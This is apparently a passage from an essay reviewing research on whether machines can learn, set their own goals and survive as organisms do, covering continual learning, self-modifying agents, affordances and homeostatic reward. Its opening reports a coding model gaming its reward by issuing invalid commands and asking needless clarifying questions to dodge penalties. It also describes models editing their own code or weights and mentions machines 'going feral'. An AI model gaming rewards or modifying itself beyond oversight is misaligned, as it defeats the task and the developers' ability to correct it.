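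Composer also learned things that Cursor did not want. The company at first threw out examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model began avoiding bad rewards by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it began asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, because the reward system did not penalise it for code it hadn't written. Engineers noticed both problems and changed the rewards. Without these changes, continued learning would have increased the model's rewards while making it worse at its job.

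Composer's learning is therefore quite different from an animal's. People run the updates in batches, and users share the resulting model, so its weights do not build up knowledge of one programmer's project. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have published comparable accounts for their main models. Basenor's *Grok 4.2 Public Beta Live* (2026) reports Elon Musk's claim that Grok 4.2 would improve every week from real use and feedback. Those improvements could come from new training, or from better instructions or tools.

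### Learning with no final target

All the methods so far improve a system at something that people chose. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a definition of learning without this limit. They call a system open-ended, relative to an observer, if its products are both novel and learnable. The products are novel if they become harder and harder to predict once the observer stops studying the system. They are learnable if the observer can predict a given product better after studying more of the products that came before it.

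A system is open-ended if it keeps producing things that an observer finds both novel and learnable. A clock is learnable but soon stops producing anything new. A stream of random digits is not learnable, because studying the earlier digits doesn't help to predict the later ones. The history of technology meets both conditions, since an engineer from 1900 could not have predicted a smartphone but could have come to understand one by studying the steps in between. Because the definition depends on the observer, a system might be open-ended to a child and predictable to its designer. The definition also doesn't require usefulness, so a machine could keep producing novel, learnable things that do not help it survive.

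POET, which Rui Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, generates its own challenges. It starts with a simulated two-legged walker on an easy course, and then repeats these steps:

- It alters existing courses to make new ones, with features such as gaps, stumps and rougher ground.
- It keeps new courses that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers.
- It trains a walker on each course.
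- It tries walkers on one another's courses and moves one across if it does better than the resident.

The transfers helped in ways that are hard to plan. One walker on flat ground had settled into shuffling along on a knee. When a copy of it was moved to a course with stumps, it had to learn to stand upright to get over them, and after it returned to flat ground, it walked better there too. POET also solved difficult courses that the same training method could not solve when training started directly on them. But people supplied the body, the simulator, the kinds of obstacle and the measure of success, so a walker could meet new combinations of gaps and stumps but not other kinds of problem, such as a flood or an empty battery.

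The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, changes its own program. It starts with a coding agent, made up of a language model and the code that gives it tools and instructions. The agent proposes a change to that code, and the changed version attempts a set of programming problems. Working versions go into an archive, from which the system picks versions to change next. Because the archive keeps weaker versions as well as the best one, a change that looks poor can still lead to a better one later. The agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on problems from SWE-bench, which uses real software faults, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Its improvements included better ways to edit files and manage long contexts.

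The language model's weights did not change in these runs, and people chose the problems, the scoring and the rules of the archive. Programming problems were a sensible way to improve a programming agent because it needs programming skill to rewrite itself, so an agent that scores better might also be better at improving itself. Programming problems have no such link to finding food or repairing a gearbox.

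A 2026 experiment extended self-modification to the weights. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes how Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues gave a model with 27 billion weights access to its own weights and some marked mathematics problems. They switched off the ordinary training tools, so the model had to edit the weights directly. In eight sessions, it submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best submitted edit raised its accuracy on unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, another raised it by four points, and the third made no significant difference. Three smaller models either made no edit or broke themselves.

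Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. The researchers supplied the problems, limited the model to 20 test runs and recommended that a person approve every version the model made of itself. Nobody appears to have replicated the result.

In related work at MIT, GPT-6 Astra edited a much smaller model and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. The Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* explains that the edit fixed a known fault, which makes the gain less dramatic than it looks. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher who was not involved, thought Astra could probably do this only because its training had included earlier experiments by people.

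None of these systems has shown that it can keep producing useful novelty indefinitely, and no finite experiment could show this. Jaeger and others argue on separate grounds that no algorithm can be open-ended in the way organisms are. The experiments do not settle that question, but they show that a program can produce some challenges and improvements that nobody specified individually.

### Whether good notes are enough

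Researchers disagree about whether a machine needs to change its weights after training. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay on the site of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, presents and rejects the following argument that it doesn't. New employees often take six months to become productive, which suggests that learning on the job is essential. But a model that could keep six months of work in its context window and learn from it there might not need to change its weights. Training is expensive, but developers pay for it once and spread the cost over billions of uses. Models have also become better at learning within a session.

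The amount of text is large but within reason. Someone who reads, hears and writes a total of 20,000 words each working day gets through 2.5 million words in 125 days. At about three-quarters of a word per token, that is roughly 3.3 million tokens, nearly 17 times what Composer 2.5 can take in at once. A system that kept only notes on the important parts would need much less room.

People can also read and correct notes, delete one without disturbing the rest and, as Tablan and colleagues showed, pass them to a different model. Changing the weights makes earlier safety checks out of date. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that this loss of certification is the main drawback of updating a deployed model, because the test reports and safety reviews all refer to one set of weights. An agent that cannot easily test itself after an update has even more reason not to change its weights.

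The first argument for changing the weights is that notes keep growing. A model has to store intermediate results for every token in its context window, so a lifetime of experience would become unmanageable. The essay on Patel's site argues that people compress experience when they learn, which helps them apply it to new situations. A driver, for example, can brake without recalling every previous journey. Some skills, such as swimming, are also hard to put into words.

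Sutton and Javed base their argument on what they call the big world hypothesis. The world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent can only approximate it, and must keep revising that approximation as it meets new parts of the world. Longer initial training would improve the approximation but would not remove the need to revise it. This is a strong argument for continual learning, but it doesn't settle whether the learning has to change the model's weights, because revising a note also changes what an agent does. The argument for changing the weights is strongest when the agent needs a better way of perceiving or moving, because a note can only help it use abilities the model already has.

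The experiments give each side some support. Notes improved agents' results at repeated banking tasks, while changing the weights worked better in the adversarial task that Fallah and colleagues studied. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* concludes that prompts alone are insufficient in most of the conditions it tested. But the small model it tested may have been worse at using instructions than a frontier model, and several ways of changing the weights also failed.

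People in the field also disagree about how soon this will improve. According to Transformer, Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" that would take more than a few years to solve. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said some evidence suggested the problem was easier than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. The work published in 2026 falls short of such a solution. It includes useful memory systems and a coding model that changes every few hours, but the broadest comparison found no method that could learn new skills, revise old facts and ignore noise equally well.

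How a machine needs to learn to survive probably depends on what has changed. If someone moves a robot's charger, a note of the new location is enough. Cully's injured robot needed only its stored map of gaits. If its surroundings changed so much that no stored gait worked, it would have to learn a new way of moving, which a written note could not supply. A machine facing both kinds of change would probably need quick notes and slower changes to its weights, much as mammals rely on both the hippocampus and the neocortex. It would also have to decide for itself which experiences were worth learning from and notice when an update had made it worse, which Cursor's engineers still do for Composer.

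## Whether only organisms can have their own goals and find new uses for things

Better batteries and learning methods might narrow the gaps in self-maintenance and learning. Some biologists and philosophers think a further gap would remain, because organisms have their own goals and can find unforeseen uses for things. Roli and colleagues argue that no machine built with present methods can have its own goals or find such uses.

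### The argument from affordances

An affordance is an opportunity or obstacle that a situation presents to an agent, given the agent's goals and abilities. The psychologist James Gibson introduced the idea in the 1960s. A cat can climb stairs but a robot on small wheels can't, so stairs are an opportunity only for the cat. A locked door is an obstacle only to someone who wants to go through it.

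A screwdriver's maker means it to tighten screws, but people also use it to open paint tins, wedge doors and scrape putty off windows. Roli and colleagues use examples like this one to argue that AI as people now build it cannot have general intelligence. Their argument has four premises:

1. General intelligence requires finding and exploiting affordances, including new ones.
2. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance.
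3. An algorithm cannot handle what nobody can list in advance.
4. AI agents, including robots, are algorithms.

They use "algorithm" to mean any procedure that could run on a universal Turing machine, Alan Turing's mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. This includes neural networks as well as rules that people write, because both run on ordinary computers.

### Whether survival takes new uses

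The demand that an agent find new uses for things seems reasonable if the agent has to survive in unforeseen conditions. A driver stuck in deep snow, for example, might dig with a hubcap and use the floor mats as blankets.

However, a use can be new to the agent without being new in the sense that the argument needs. Someone who opens a paint tin with a screwdriver for the first time has found a use that is new to them, even though painters have long known it. Roli and colleagues accept that a program could find this use if it could deduce it from what it already represents, such as facts about levers and lids. They deny that it could find a use that does not follow from anything it represents. The driver with the hubcap doesn't seem to need that ability, because they only have to combine what they already know about hubcaps, snow and shovels.

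Roli and colleagues hold that even bacteria must be able to exploit new opportunities, though in a much more limited way than crows or chimpanzees. Kauffman and Roli (2021), in *The world is not a theorem*, explain how this can happen without insight. Helpful mutations may give a colony of bacteria a better way of reaching food. Water that got into the lungs of some fish allowed the swim bladder to evolve. If accident followed by selection counts as finding a new use, then trying things at random and keeping what works should arguably count too when a robot does it. Yet Roli and colleagues dismiss a robot's random trials as "blind luck".

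### Whether anyone could list the uses

The claim that nobody can list all of an object's uses is plausible. Nobody in 1900 could have listed prising the battery out of a mobile phone as a use for a screwdriver. A screwdriver's uses depend on who holds it, what they want and what else is around, and all of these change.

Kauffman and Roli describe the number of uses as indefinite, meaning neither finite nor infinite. They conclude that set theory, and therefore the mathematics built on it, cannot model affordances. Two sets are equal if they have the same members, so comparing the uses of a screwdriver with those of a chisel would require knowing every use that either will ever have. This conclusion goes too far, because the uses that people have found by a given date form an ordinary set, and mathematicians can model a set that grows, though they may be unable to predict which use people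 will find next.

Kauffman and Roli consider the objection that a detailed enough description of the physical world would already contain every use an object could have. They reply that someone has to choose which quantities to describe, and can base that choice only on what has mattered so far. This is a good reply to anyone who hopes to predict the tools of the next century, but a robot trying to open a paint tin has an easier problem. If its arm can push, twist and lever, it can already make the movement that opens the tin, whether or not anyone has listed that movement as a use.

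The robot still has to find that movement. If opening the tin takes four steps in the right order and the robot can do any of 100 things at each step, there are 100 million possible sequences.

| What the robot has to go on | Number of options to search |
|---|---|
| Nothing until the tin opens | 100 × 100 × 100 × 100 = 100 million |
| A sign after each step that it was the right one | At most 100 + 100 + 100 + 100 = 400 |
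| Enough knowledge to narrow each step to three options | 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 |

Random search is hopeless in the first case but practical in the others. The main difficulty is therefore that the robot has to know which few possibilities are worth trying, and it matters less that nobody can list them all. In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) call this the problem of relevance and argue that algorithms cannot solve it.

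### Whether an algorithm needs a list

The third premise, that an algorithm cannot handle what nobody can list, is the most doubtful. A few grammar rules can generate "The tin is open", "Ana knows that the tin is open", "Ben doubts that Ana knows that the tin is open" and so on without end, and nobody has to list the sentences. A program might similarly combine facts about shapes, materials and movements into uses that nobody had written down.

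Kauffman and Roli answer a similar objection about real numbers. There are infinitely many real numbers, but people can write them all with digits they already know, whereas a use that does not exist yet has no name. Roli and colleagues illustrate the point with LEGO bricks, which fit together in fixed ways that allow a huge number of models. Someone with sticky tape and a knife can also join and cut the bricks in ways that their design did not allow for. Roli and colleagues think an algorithm can only recombine the bricks it has, while an organism can also do what the person with tape and a knife does.

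But describing a new use doesn't require new symbols. The 26 letters were enough to write "phone repair" before anyone had a phone. Kauffman and Roli would say that those letters meant nothing until somebody had a phone to repair. They compare this with Jorge Luis Borges's story of a library that holds every possible 410-page book, where only a reader can tell a meaningful book from a random string of letters. With this reply, they would be changing their argument, conceding that a program could generate a description of the new use and denying only that the description would mean anything to the program. But a program may not need to understand the description to open a tin, if it can generate a movement and check whether the lid comes off.

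An algorithm can also deal with things its designers never imagined. A digital camera made in 2000 can photograph a phone made in 2020, because its grid of pixels can record almost any object. A robot with a camera could likewise notice the shape of an unfamiliar tool and try using it.

Roli and colleagues address the objection that neural networks find patterns nobody told them to look for. They reply that designers still choose the data, the variables and the measure of success, and that without a goal, a program would have no basis for selecting a useful pattern over a coincidence. Their point about goals is strong, but the one about variables is weaker, because people find new uses for things even though evolution fixed which signals their eyes and ears can detect.

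They also consider the point that AI systems often surprise their makers. They reply that a surprising chess move still follows from the program, even if no human could have worked it out. That is right, so surprise alone proves little. But when a robot pries at a lid and its camera shows the lid rising, the result depends on the lid as well as the program, so the robot has learned something that nobody put into its software.

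Roli and colleagues link their argument to the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen's view that no single formal model can capture everything an organism might do. They compare this with Kurt Gödel's proof that number theory is incomplete, but concede that mathematicians very rarely come across statements that the theory can neither prove nor disprove. They also concede that people can always extend a model to cover a behaviour it missed, though this process would never end. If gaps in a model are that rare in practice, a machine could survive for a very long time without meeting one, and a machine that kept learning might extend its own model when it did.

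### Whether a body makes a difference

Roli and colleagues accept that robots differ from programs on a server, because a robot's behaviour also depends on its body and surroundings, and it can learn from both. They still think that robots cannot exploit new affordances. They imagine a robot that has to open coconuts with only an engine block, which it has been using as a paperweight. By moving about at random, it might discover that the block has hard, sharp corners, but it would not know that the corners matter and the block's position on the floor does not. It might also need several steps, none of which would show that it was getting closer to a solution. If its programmers gave it enough knowledge to work out the answer, Roli and colleagues would say that it had not discovered anything.

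This standard is too strict, because people also rely on general knowledge when they improvise. Someone who has learned from rocks and hammers that hard things break brittle things can apply this to an engine block, and we would normally call that a discovery. By Chollet's standard of novelty, programmers would deserve the credit if they had stored the fact that engine blocks open coconuts, but much less if the robot had learned about hardness from other objects and then tried the block.

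The earlier paper by Kauffman and Roli seems to grant robots more ability to find new uses for things. They imagine robots mining a distant planet. One robot dents its side on a rock, and the dent happens to fit the way obsidian sticks out of the surrounding rock, so the robot starts using it to detect obsidian. Another robot has a bump from a manufacturing fault, which lets it recognise the dented robot and follow it to the obsidian. Kauffman and Roli allow the robots to name these features and use them in their control programs. They deny only that any program could have predicted the dents and bumps. That is hard to reconcile with the later conclusion that robots cannot exploit new affordances, since crows can't predict their future opportunities either.

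Roboticists already treat affordances as something a robot can learn. *Building Affordance Relations for Robotic Agents* (2021), a review, describes one approach that represents an affordance as a relation between an object, an action and its effect. A robot could learn that levering with a thin, stiff tip lifts lids, and then try a butter knife. But if its designers gave it no way to detect magnetism, it would probably not try using a magnetised screwdriver to pick up a dropped screw. So the objection of Roli and colleagues has some force against particular robots, but this limit comes from their sensors and models, which could be different in the next design.

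Roli and colleagues also argue that an AI agent isn't an agent because its inputs fully determine its outputs. This overlooks memory, since two copies of an agent with different notes from their pasts can respond differently to the same request. The stronger version of their argument is that an organism also builds and maintains the body that makes its choices. That version depends on autopoiesis and has little bearing on whether machines can find new uses for a screwdriver.

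*Computation as Organisation* (2026) challenges the contrast between organisms and algorithms by arguing that living cells compute too. It defines computing as maintaining structured relations over time under constraints, which cells do. Jaeger and colleagues reject this kind of argument. They point out that Turing's theory described a person calculating by rote, and they think it is a mistake to treat a simulation of a process as the process itself. They are right that a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. But a robot's program can move a real screwdriver and remove a lid, whichever definition of computing is correct.

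### Asking language models for unusual uses

Psychologists have long tested creativity by asking people for unusual uses of everyday objects. In 2023, Mika Koivisto and Simone Grassini asked 256 people and three chatbots for unusual uses of a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. The chatbots' ideas scored higher on average, but the best human ideas matched or beat theirs. Yufei Tian and colleagues built a harder test called MacGyver, with more than 1,600 practical problems that call for using objects in unusual ways. Language models attempted a wide range of the problems but often proposed physically impossible actions. Much stronger models have appeared since both studies.

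The results count against the idea that a program can only repeat uses that its programmers entered, because nobody gave the chatbots a list of uses for a candle. They are much weaker evidence against the full argument. The models' training text probably included many unusual uses for common objects. A suggestion could also score well in the creativity test without anyone trying it. And the researchers chose the object and asked the question.

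A better experiment would give a robot an object invented after its training and a problem nobody had pointed out, and let it try things physically. If it regularly found uses that worked, this would show that a machine can improvise well enough to help itself survive. The result might not persuade Roli and colleagues. They acknowledge the objection that no experiment could separate real agency from a good imitation, and reply that their account explains more about organisms, including how they repair themselves. That is a reason to accept the account as a theory of organisms, but it does not identify a practical task that an algorithm would fail.

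### Purposes from inside and outside

Roli and colleagues attribute algorithms' inability to find new uses for things entirely to their lack of goals. In their view, an algorithm cannot want anything, so nothing matters to it and it cannot tell which uses are worth finding.

Nicholson (2013), in *Organisms*, draws the usual contrast between extrinsic and intrinsic purpose. A system has an extrinsic purpose if, like a screwdriver, it works towards an end that benefits somebody else, usually its maker or user. It has an intrinsic purpose if it acts on its own behalf, ultimately to maintain its own organisation. An air conditioner's pump helps the air conditioner work, which benefits the people in the room, whereas an elephant's heart pumps blood, which benefits the elephant. Nicholson therefore says that an elephant's parts have functions but the elephant itself does not, because it isn't for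 anything.

A system that serves somebody else can still have purposes of its own. Nicholson accepts that producing milk for a farmer gives a cow a function it would not have in nature, but the cow also eats, keeps warm and heals its wounds for its own sake. So a robot's usefulness to people would not prove that it lacks purposes of its own.

Jaeger and colleagues think an organism's goals come from being fragile and mortal. For an organism, the right thing to do is at a minimum whatever keeps it alive, and they argue that a system that risks nothing by failing can only imitate motivation. Hans Jonas called the organism's situation a thermodynamic predicament. A cell dies if it stops doing the physical work that holds it together, while a stored program doesn't have to keep working to persist.

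Fragility cannot be enough for having purposes, since a candle flame also goes out when it runs short of fuel or air. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, make a similar point. A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all be stable, but for different reasons. They treat intrinsic purpose as one sign among several and not as a test that separates every organism from every possible machine. They also distinguish four abilities that people often run together:

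- Autonomy is the ability to regenerate the parts and processes that the system depends on.
- Goal-directedness is the tendency to maintain conditions in which the system can continue.
- Agency is the ability to change how it deals with its surroundings in anticipation of what may happen.
- Open-endedness is the ability to remake its own goals, senses and ways of acting.

A robot that heads for its charger before a storm would show something like goal-directedness and agency, but it would lack autonomy because it could not replace its own gears. López-Díaz and Gershenson would probably not call this agency in the full biological sense, because their theory bases such agency on self-production. Still, their distinctions let us ask which abilities a machine has, rather than a single question about whether it has a purpose of its own.

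### Small and large worlds

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, adds a contrast between small and large worlds, taken from the statistician Leonard Savage. In a small world, every problem is well-defined, with a starting point, a target and a fixed set of possible steps between them. Chess is a small world, and so is a hardware shop's stock system, in which a screwdriver is a product code, a price and a shelf number. In a large world, information is scarce, ambiguous or misleading, and an organism has to work out what its problem is before it can solve it. Someone in a smoky room with a jammed window is in a large world, and the screwdriver on the table may or may not be relevant.

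Jaeger argues that no algorithm can solve the problem of relevance, because trying to do so leads to a regress. To search for a solution, a program needs to know which possibilities to consider. Choosing them requires another search over another set of possibilities, and so on. Even a bacterium avoids this regress, Jaeger says, because it has evolved mechanisms that distinguish food from poison.

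The bacterium is not a convincing example for his side. Evolution stopped the regress by giving it a fixed set of detectors, and designers or training could do the same for a machine. The detectors are also fallible, since *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it cannot use as food. If a fixed and fallible mechanism is enough to put the bacterium in a large world, it should arguably be enough for a robot.

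What is relevant also depends on the body, as Jaeger and colleagues illustrate with two organisms that live in water. For a microscopic paramecium, water is like thick syrup that it has to drill through. A porpoise hardly notices how thick the water is, but its shape has to let the water flow smoothly past. The same is true of machines. A puddle can ruin a small delivery robot but doesn't affect a tractor.

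Jaeger says that an algorithm has access to everything in its small world. This may be true of a chess program, but a robot's camera can't see through a wall, and its map may be wrong. If someone moves its charger, the robot faces a problem that its software does not describe. Jaeger would answer that the software still works only with the signals its sensors encode. That is correct, but the robot's chances of survival depend on the real charger, so the robot still has to deal with things outside its program's small world.

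Some engineers are using the idea of relevance to guide design. *Realize What Matters* (2026) turns the theory that Jaeger and colleagues build on into principles for organising large amounts of information for a reasoning system. It starts from the observation that relevance depends on the task. These principles could help a machine that already has a task, but they don't explain where its tasks would come from.

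### Survival needs as shaper and measure

Deery (2020), in *Intelligence in humans, non-human animals, and machines*, gives another reason to think that machines lack something evolution provides. He argues that the survival needs of a naturally evolved species are what most fundamentally shape its intelligence, and that they are also the proper standard for measuring it. Developers would have to give an artificial system some equivalent of this shaping, either by representing it explicitly or by replicating it, and Deery thinks it is unclear how they could do either. He concludes that developers cannot currently build systems that are intelligent in anything like the way animals are.

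Judging intelligence by survival needs has the advantage that a koala wouldn't be considered less intelligent for being bad at chess. It also explains why a crow's memory for hidden food is a sign of intelligence. But it would make species hard to compare, and as Legg and Hutter remarked, bacteria might rank highest by this standard. People also use their intelligence to prove theorems, which may do nothing for their survival.

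The claim about shaping is stronger. Over millions of years, hunger, cold and predators shaped animals' senses, memories and fears together, so these tend to work together when an animal is in danger. Language models learned mostly from what people wrote, and that process didn't eliminate models for failing to find energy.

Engineers can copy part of evolution with evolutionary algorithms that produce many designs, keep the best and vary them. But people usually decide what counts as best, which makes the process more like breeding cattle than like natural selection. *The Selfish Machine* agrees that superintelligent systems could be a grave danger to people if they "went feral", reproducing without human supervision and competing as wild organisms do. Letting machines evolve in this way is the most direct way to meet Deery's demand, but it might also be the least safe.

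### Rewarding a machine for staying within limits

Engineers have a more controlled way to tie a machine's behaviour to its own condition. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring more reward. Usually a designer rewards success at a task. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, which Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin set out in 2014, the reward depends on the state of the system's own body. It equals the reduction in distance from a set point, the target value of an essential variable:

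reward = distance before − distance after

Suppose a robot works best at 37°C. If it warms up from 35°C to 36.5°C, its distance from the target falls from 2 degrees to 0.5, so it receives a reward of 1.5.

| Change in temperature | Distance before | Distance after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 to 36.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 36.5 to 37 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 37 to 38.5 | 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| 38.5 to 37 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

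The same heater is therefore rewarding when the robot is cold and punishing when it is hot, much as food appeals more to a hungry animal than to a full one. The robot gains nothing overall by overheating on purpose and then cooling down, because it loses 1.5 and then gains 1.5. Reinforcement learning usually gives later rewards slightly less weight. If each step's delay reduces a reward by a tenth, overheating and then cooling down yields a total of −1.5 + 0.9 × 1.5 = −0.15, so the robot does best to stay at 37.

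If the designer squares the distances, large deviations matter more. Warming from 35 to 36 then earns a reward of 4 − 1 = 3, while warming from 36 to 37 earns only 1. This makes the robot deal with the most urgent need first when it has several.

With several variables, somebody also has to decide how to compare them. Suppose the robot's targets are 37°C and 80% charge, and ten percentage points of charge count as much as one degree. Without squaring, a robot at 36°C with 50% charge has a total distance of 1 + 3 = 4. If it uses a charger in a warm room and ends up at 38°C with 80% charge, its distance falls to 1 and its reward is 3. If the room is so hot that it ends up at 42°C with the same charge, its distance rises to 5 and its reward is −1, so it should look for another charger. If charge counted for more, the robot might choose to overheat.

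This method gives a partial answer to the claim that nothing can be relevant to an algorithm. Suppose the robot's battery is low and the cover over its charging socket has jammed. A screwdriver on the floor is worth investigating, because levering the cover open with it would let the robot charge. If the battery were full, the screwdriver would matter much less. Nobody had to label the screwdriver as relevant, although the robot would still need the ability to think of using it.

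*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a case against treating minds as computers, argues that nothing in a symbol itself determines whether someone has applied it correctly. A database that lists a poisonous berry as edible is wrong by its users' standards, but the mistake does not harm the database, whereas a bird that makes the same mistake may die. A robot that mistakes a dead socket for a working one is closer to the bird, because its battery runs down and it can learn from the drop in charge.

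### Whether a set point can be the machine's own

Jaeger and colleagues do not think this kind of regulation explains wanting. In their view, the designer has given the machine an external motive that imitates an internal one.

But no person chose 37°C as their body temperature either. Evolution set it, and people inherit it along with hunger, thirst and pain. If a system's goals are its own only when it chose them, then animals' most basic goals aren't their own. The objection therefore has to be that evolution is a better source of goals than a designer.

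In *What is a machine?*, Schulz and Hastings imagine a civilisation made of inorganic matter whose engineers build simple, self-replicating microbes. Some of the microbes drift through space, land on Earth and evolve into all the life here, including people. Schulz and Hastings think this very improbable and use it only to examine what "machine" means. If it turned out to be true, we would still feel hunger and have reasons to eat. So having a designer somewhere in its history does not stop a system from having its own goals.

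The story does not show that a designer's set point is as good as an evolved one, because in it billions of years of evolution followed the original design. Evolution also tests a set point in a way that a designer may not. Animals with a set point of 60°C would have died and left no offspring. If a designer typed 60 instead of 37, the robot would earn its full reward while its parts failed, and nothing in the formula would correct the mistake. A designer could reduce this problem by building many robots with different set points and copying those that lasted longest.

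Who benefits from a set point also matters. A room thermostat holds the air at 20°C for the people in the room, and the thermostat would work nearly as well at 15°C. A robot that keeps its battery from overheating protects itself. The robot's set point is closer to an organism's than the thermostat's is by Nicholson's standard of acting on one's own behalf, although a designer chose both.

Some animals can change the targets their bodies maintain. During a fever, the body raises its target temperature and treats its normal temperature as too cold, which can help it fight an infection. A robot with a fixed target cannot do this. A designer could program a rule for raising the target, but a robot with more control over its goals would revise its targets when it learned that the old ones no longer protected it. López-Díaz and Gershenson reserve the term "open-endedness" for systems that can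 remake their own standards in this way.

A machine seems able to survive if it has a set point that tracks what it needs to continue, acts on that set point, and can correct it when it is wrong. Who first chose the set point matters much less. Someone who thinks that having a goal also requires making oneself, or caring about the outcome, will not consider these conditions enough for a goal.

### The reply that the idea of a machine is out of date

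Bongard and Levin (2021), in *Living Things Are Not (20th Century) Machines*, reject the whole contrast. They do not think that living things are like clocks or steam engines. They think that critics such as Nicholson compare organisms with old machines and then draw conclusions about all possible machines. They answer several of the usual contrasts:

| Usual contrast | Bongard and Levin's reply |
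|---|---|
| People design machines, but organisms evolve | Evolutionary algorithms now produce robots, jet engines and other designs |
| Machines are predictable | Engineers often cannot predict what a trained network or a swarm of robots will do |
| Machines cannot make machines like themselves | Some 3D printers can make almost all of their own parts |
| Machines separate hardware from software | Some robots use the physics of their bodies to compute, and some recover from damage by changing shape |
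| Organisms do not separate hardware from software | Experimenters can change the body plan a flatworm regrows without changing its genes |

The flatworm experiments are also evidence about whose goal a set point is. A flatworm can regrow missing parts, and a pattern of voltages across its cells guides what it builds. When researchers changed this pattern, the worms kept regenerating with two heads, although their genes were normal. People had set the new target, but the worms' own cells kept building toward it. This suggests that a goal can come from outside and still become the system's own, at least when the system builds and repairs itself.

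Bongard and Levin had also worked on robots made of living cells. An evolutionary algorithm searched for arrangements of frog skin and heart-muscle cells that moved quickly in simulation, and researchers then built the best ones by microsurgery. People chose movement as the goal, but the cells also kept up their own chemistry, as a cow does while it gives milk. These robots are hard to classify strictly as either organisms or machines.

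Their reply works well against the claim that no machine could ever have goals of its own. It is less informative about today's machines, partly because its definition of "machine" includes domesticated animals. A cow has goals of its own, but that does not show that a digital robot can. They also don't fully answer one of Nicholson's later points, that people can stop a machine, take it apart and restart it. They reply that modern machines are hard to understand in pieces and depend on other technology. Both points are true, but people can still switch off most robots and restart them.

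Bongard and Levin acknowledge that organisms still differ greatly from machines because they have goals at many levels and their parts can solve problems by themselves. As a tadpole turns into a frog, the organs of its face move towards the right arrangement even if experimenters have put them in the wrong places. Engineers rarely build machines whose parts can do this, though Bongard and Levin see no reason in principle why they couldn't.

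In a later essay, *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, Levin asks why trial and error over millions of years should be the only way to make minds, when engineers can use the same process and add planning. He also rejects the opposite claim, that living things simply are machines. For Levin, describing something as having goals is a proposal about how to deal with it, which experiments can test. Describing a robot as wanting to recharge is justified if it lets us predict where the robot will go when someone moves its charger. Jaeger would object that this makes goals depend on what is convenient for an observer.

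The two sides disagree more about digital machines than about robots made of living cells. Roli and colleagues are open to the possibility that biological robots could escape the limits of algorithms, and Jaeger expects general AI to come from a biology laboratory if it is ever achieved. Hossaini accepts that current systems pursue only goals that people assign, but thinks digital systems could plausibly develop agency like an organism's, even without high intelligence. The hardest case would be a robot that ran on an ordinary computer, repaired and replaced its own parts, and revised its set points when they stopped protecting it. Jaeger would still see an algorithm following instructions, because the robot's software and hardware would remain separate, while Bongard and Levin would be more likely to ask what the robot could do.

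## What language gives an organism and what machines have of it

An animal with goals still has to learn how to meet them. It needs to know which foods are safe and which places are dangerous, and it may not survive learning this by trial and error. Language lets people learn from other people's experience. If one person falls ill after eating a mushroom, everyone they tell can avoid that kind of mushroom.

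### Learning from other people's mistakes

John Krakauer, a neurologist at Johns Hopkins University, used juggling as an example at the Santa Fe workshop that Millhouse and colleagues summarize. Juggling is very hard to learn unless a teacher explains a few crucial steps. The learner then practises until the movements are automatic and no longer has to think about the explanation. Krakauer called the result an "intelligent reflex". He noted that certain skills are almost impossible to teach to other animals, because nobody can tell them the steps.

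The explanation spares beginners from having to discover the method themselves, though they still drop balls and need practice. This help matters much more when mistakes are dangerous. For example, a traveller can learn from others that the ice is thin near the river mouth instead of falling through it.

Animals can warn one another without language. Vervet monkeys give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. John Marzluff and colleagues at the University of Washington trapped crows while wearing a distinctive mask, and crows they had never trapped later scolded people who wore it. But these warnings work only while the danger is in view. A person can describe a snake they saw last week, explain what to do about it, and write this down for people not yet born.

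Relying on others is also risky because they may be wrong or lying. Fork-tailed drongos, birds of southern Africa, give false alarm calls and take the food that meerkats drop as they run for cover. Anthropic's shopkeeper agent was also easy to talk into bad deals.

Most organisms survive without language, but it matters a great deal to humans, who live in places where few people could work out alone how to stay alive. Someone who arrived in the Arctic without any advice on clothing, shelter or hunting would probably not survive long.

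Robots, unlike animals, can also gain a skill without practice or explanation, because engineers can copy a trained controller from one robot to another of the same design. Copying works badly when the bodies differ, since a gait for six legs is no use to a robot with four, but an instruction such as "avoid the soft ground by the gate" could help both. One language model's notes can also help a different model. Tablan and colleagues tested two models, and each did better with the other's notes.

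### How far language models have overtaken the claim

Machines can now use ordinary language competently, so in that sense they have language. Current language models hold long conversations, follow detailed instructions, and translate and explain difficult texts. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges written messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a version of this test in 2025 with five-minute conversations. When they told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a persona, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time.

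Efimov, Dubrovsky and Matveev (2023), in *What's Stopping Us Achieving Artificial General Intelligence?*, object that Turing's test covers only written exchanges and leaves out gestures and everything physical. A critic can therefore accept the result and still argue that machines lack one or more of the following:

- Grounding is the connection between words and what they stand for.
- Understanding is harder to define, but it involves more than producing a suitable reply.
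- Efficient learning would let a machine pick up a language from about as much experience as a child has.
- Having something of one's own to say means using words to express one's own needs or aims.

### Symbols that lead only to other symbols

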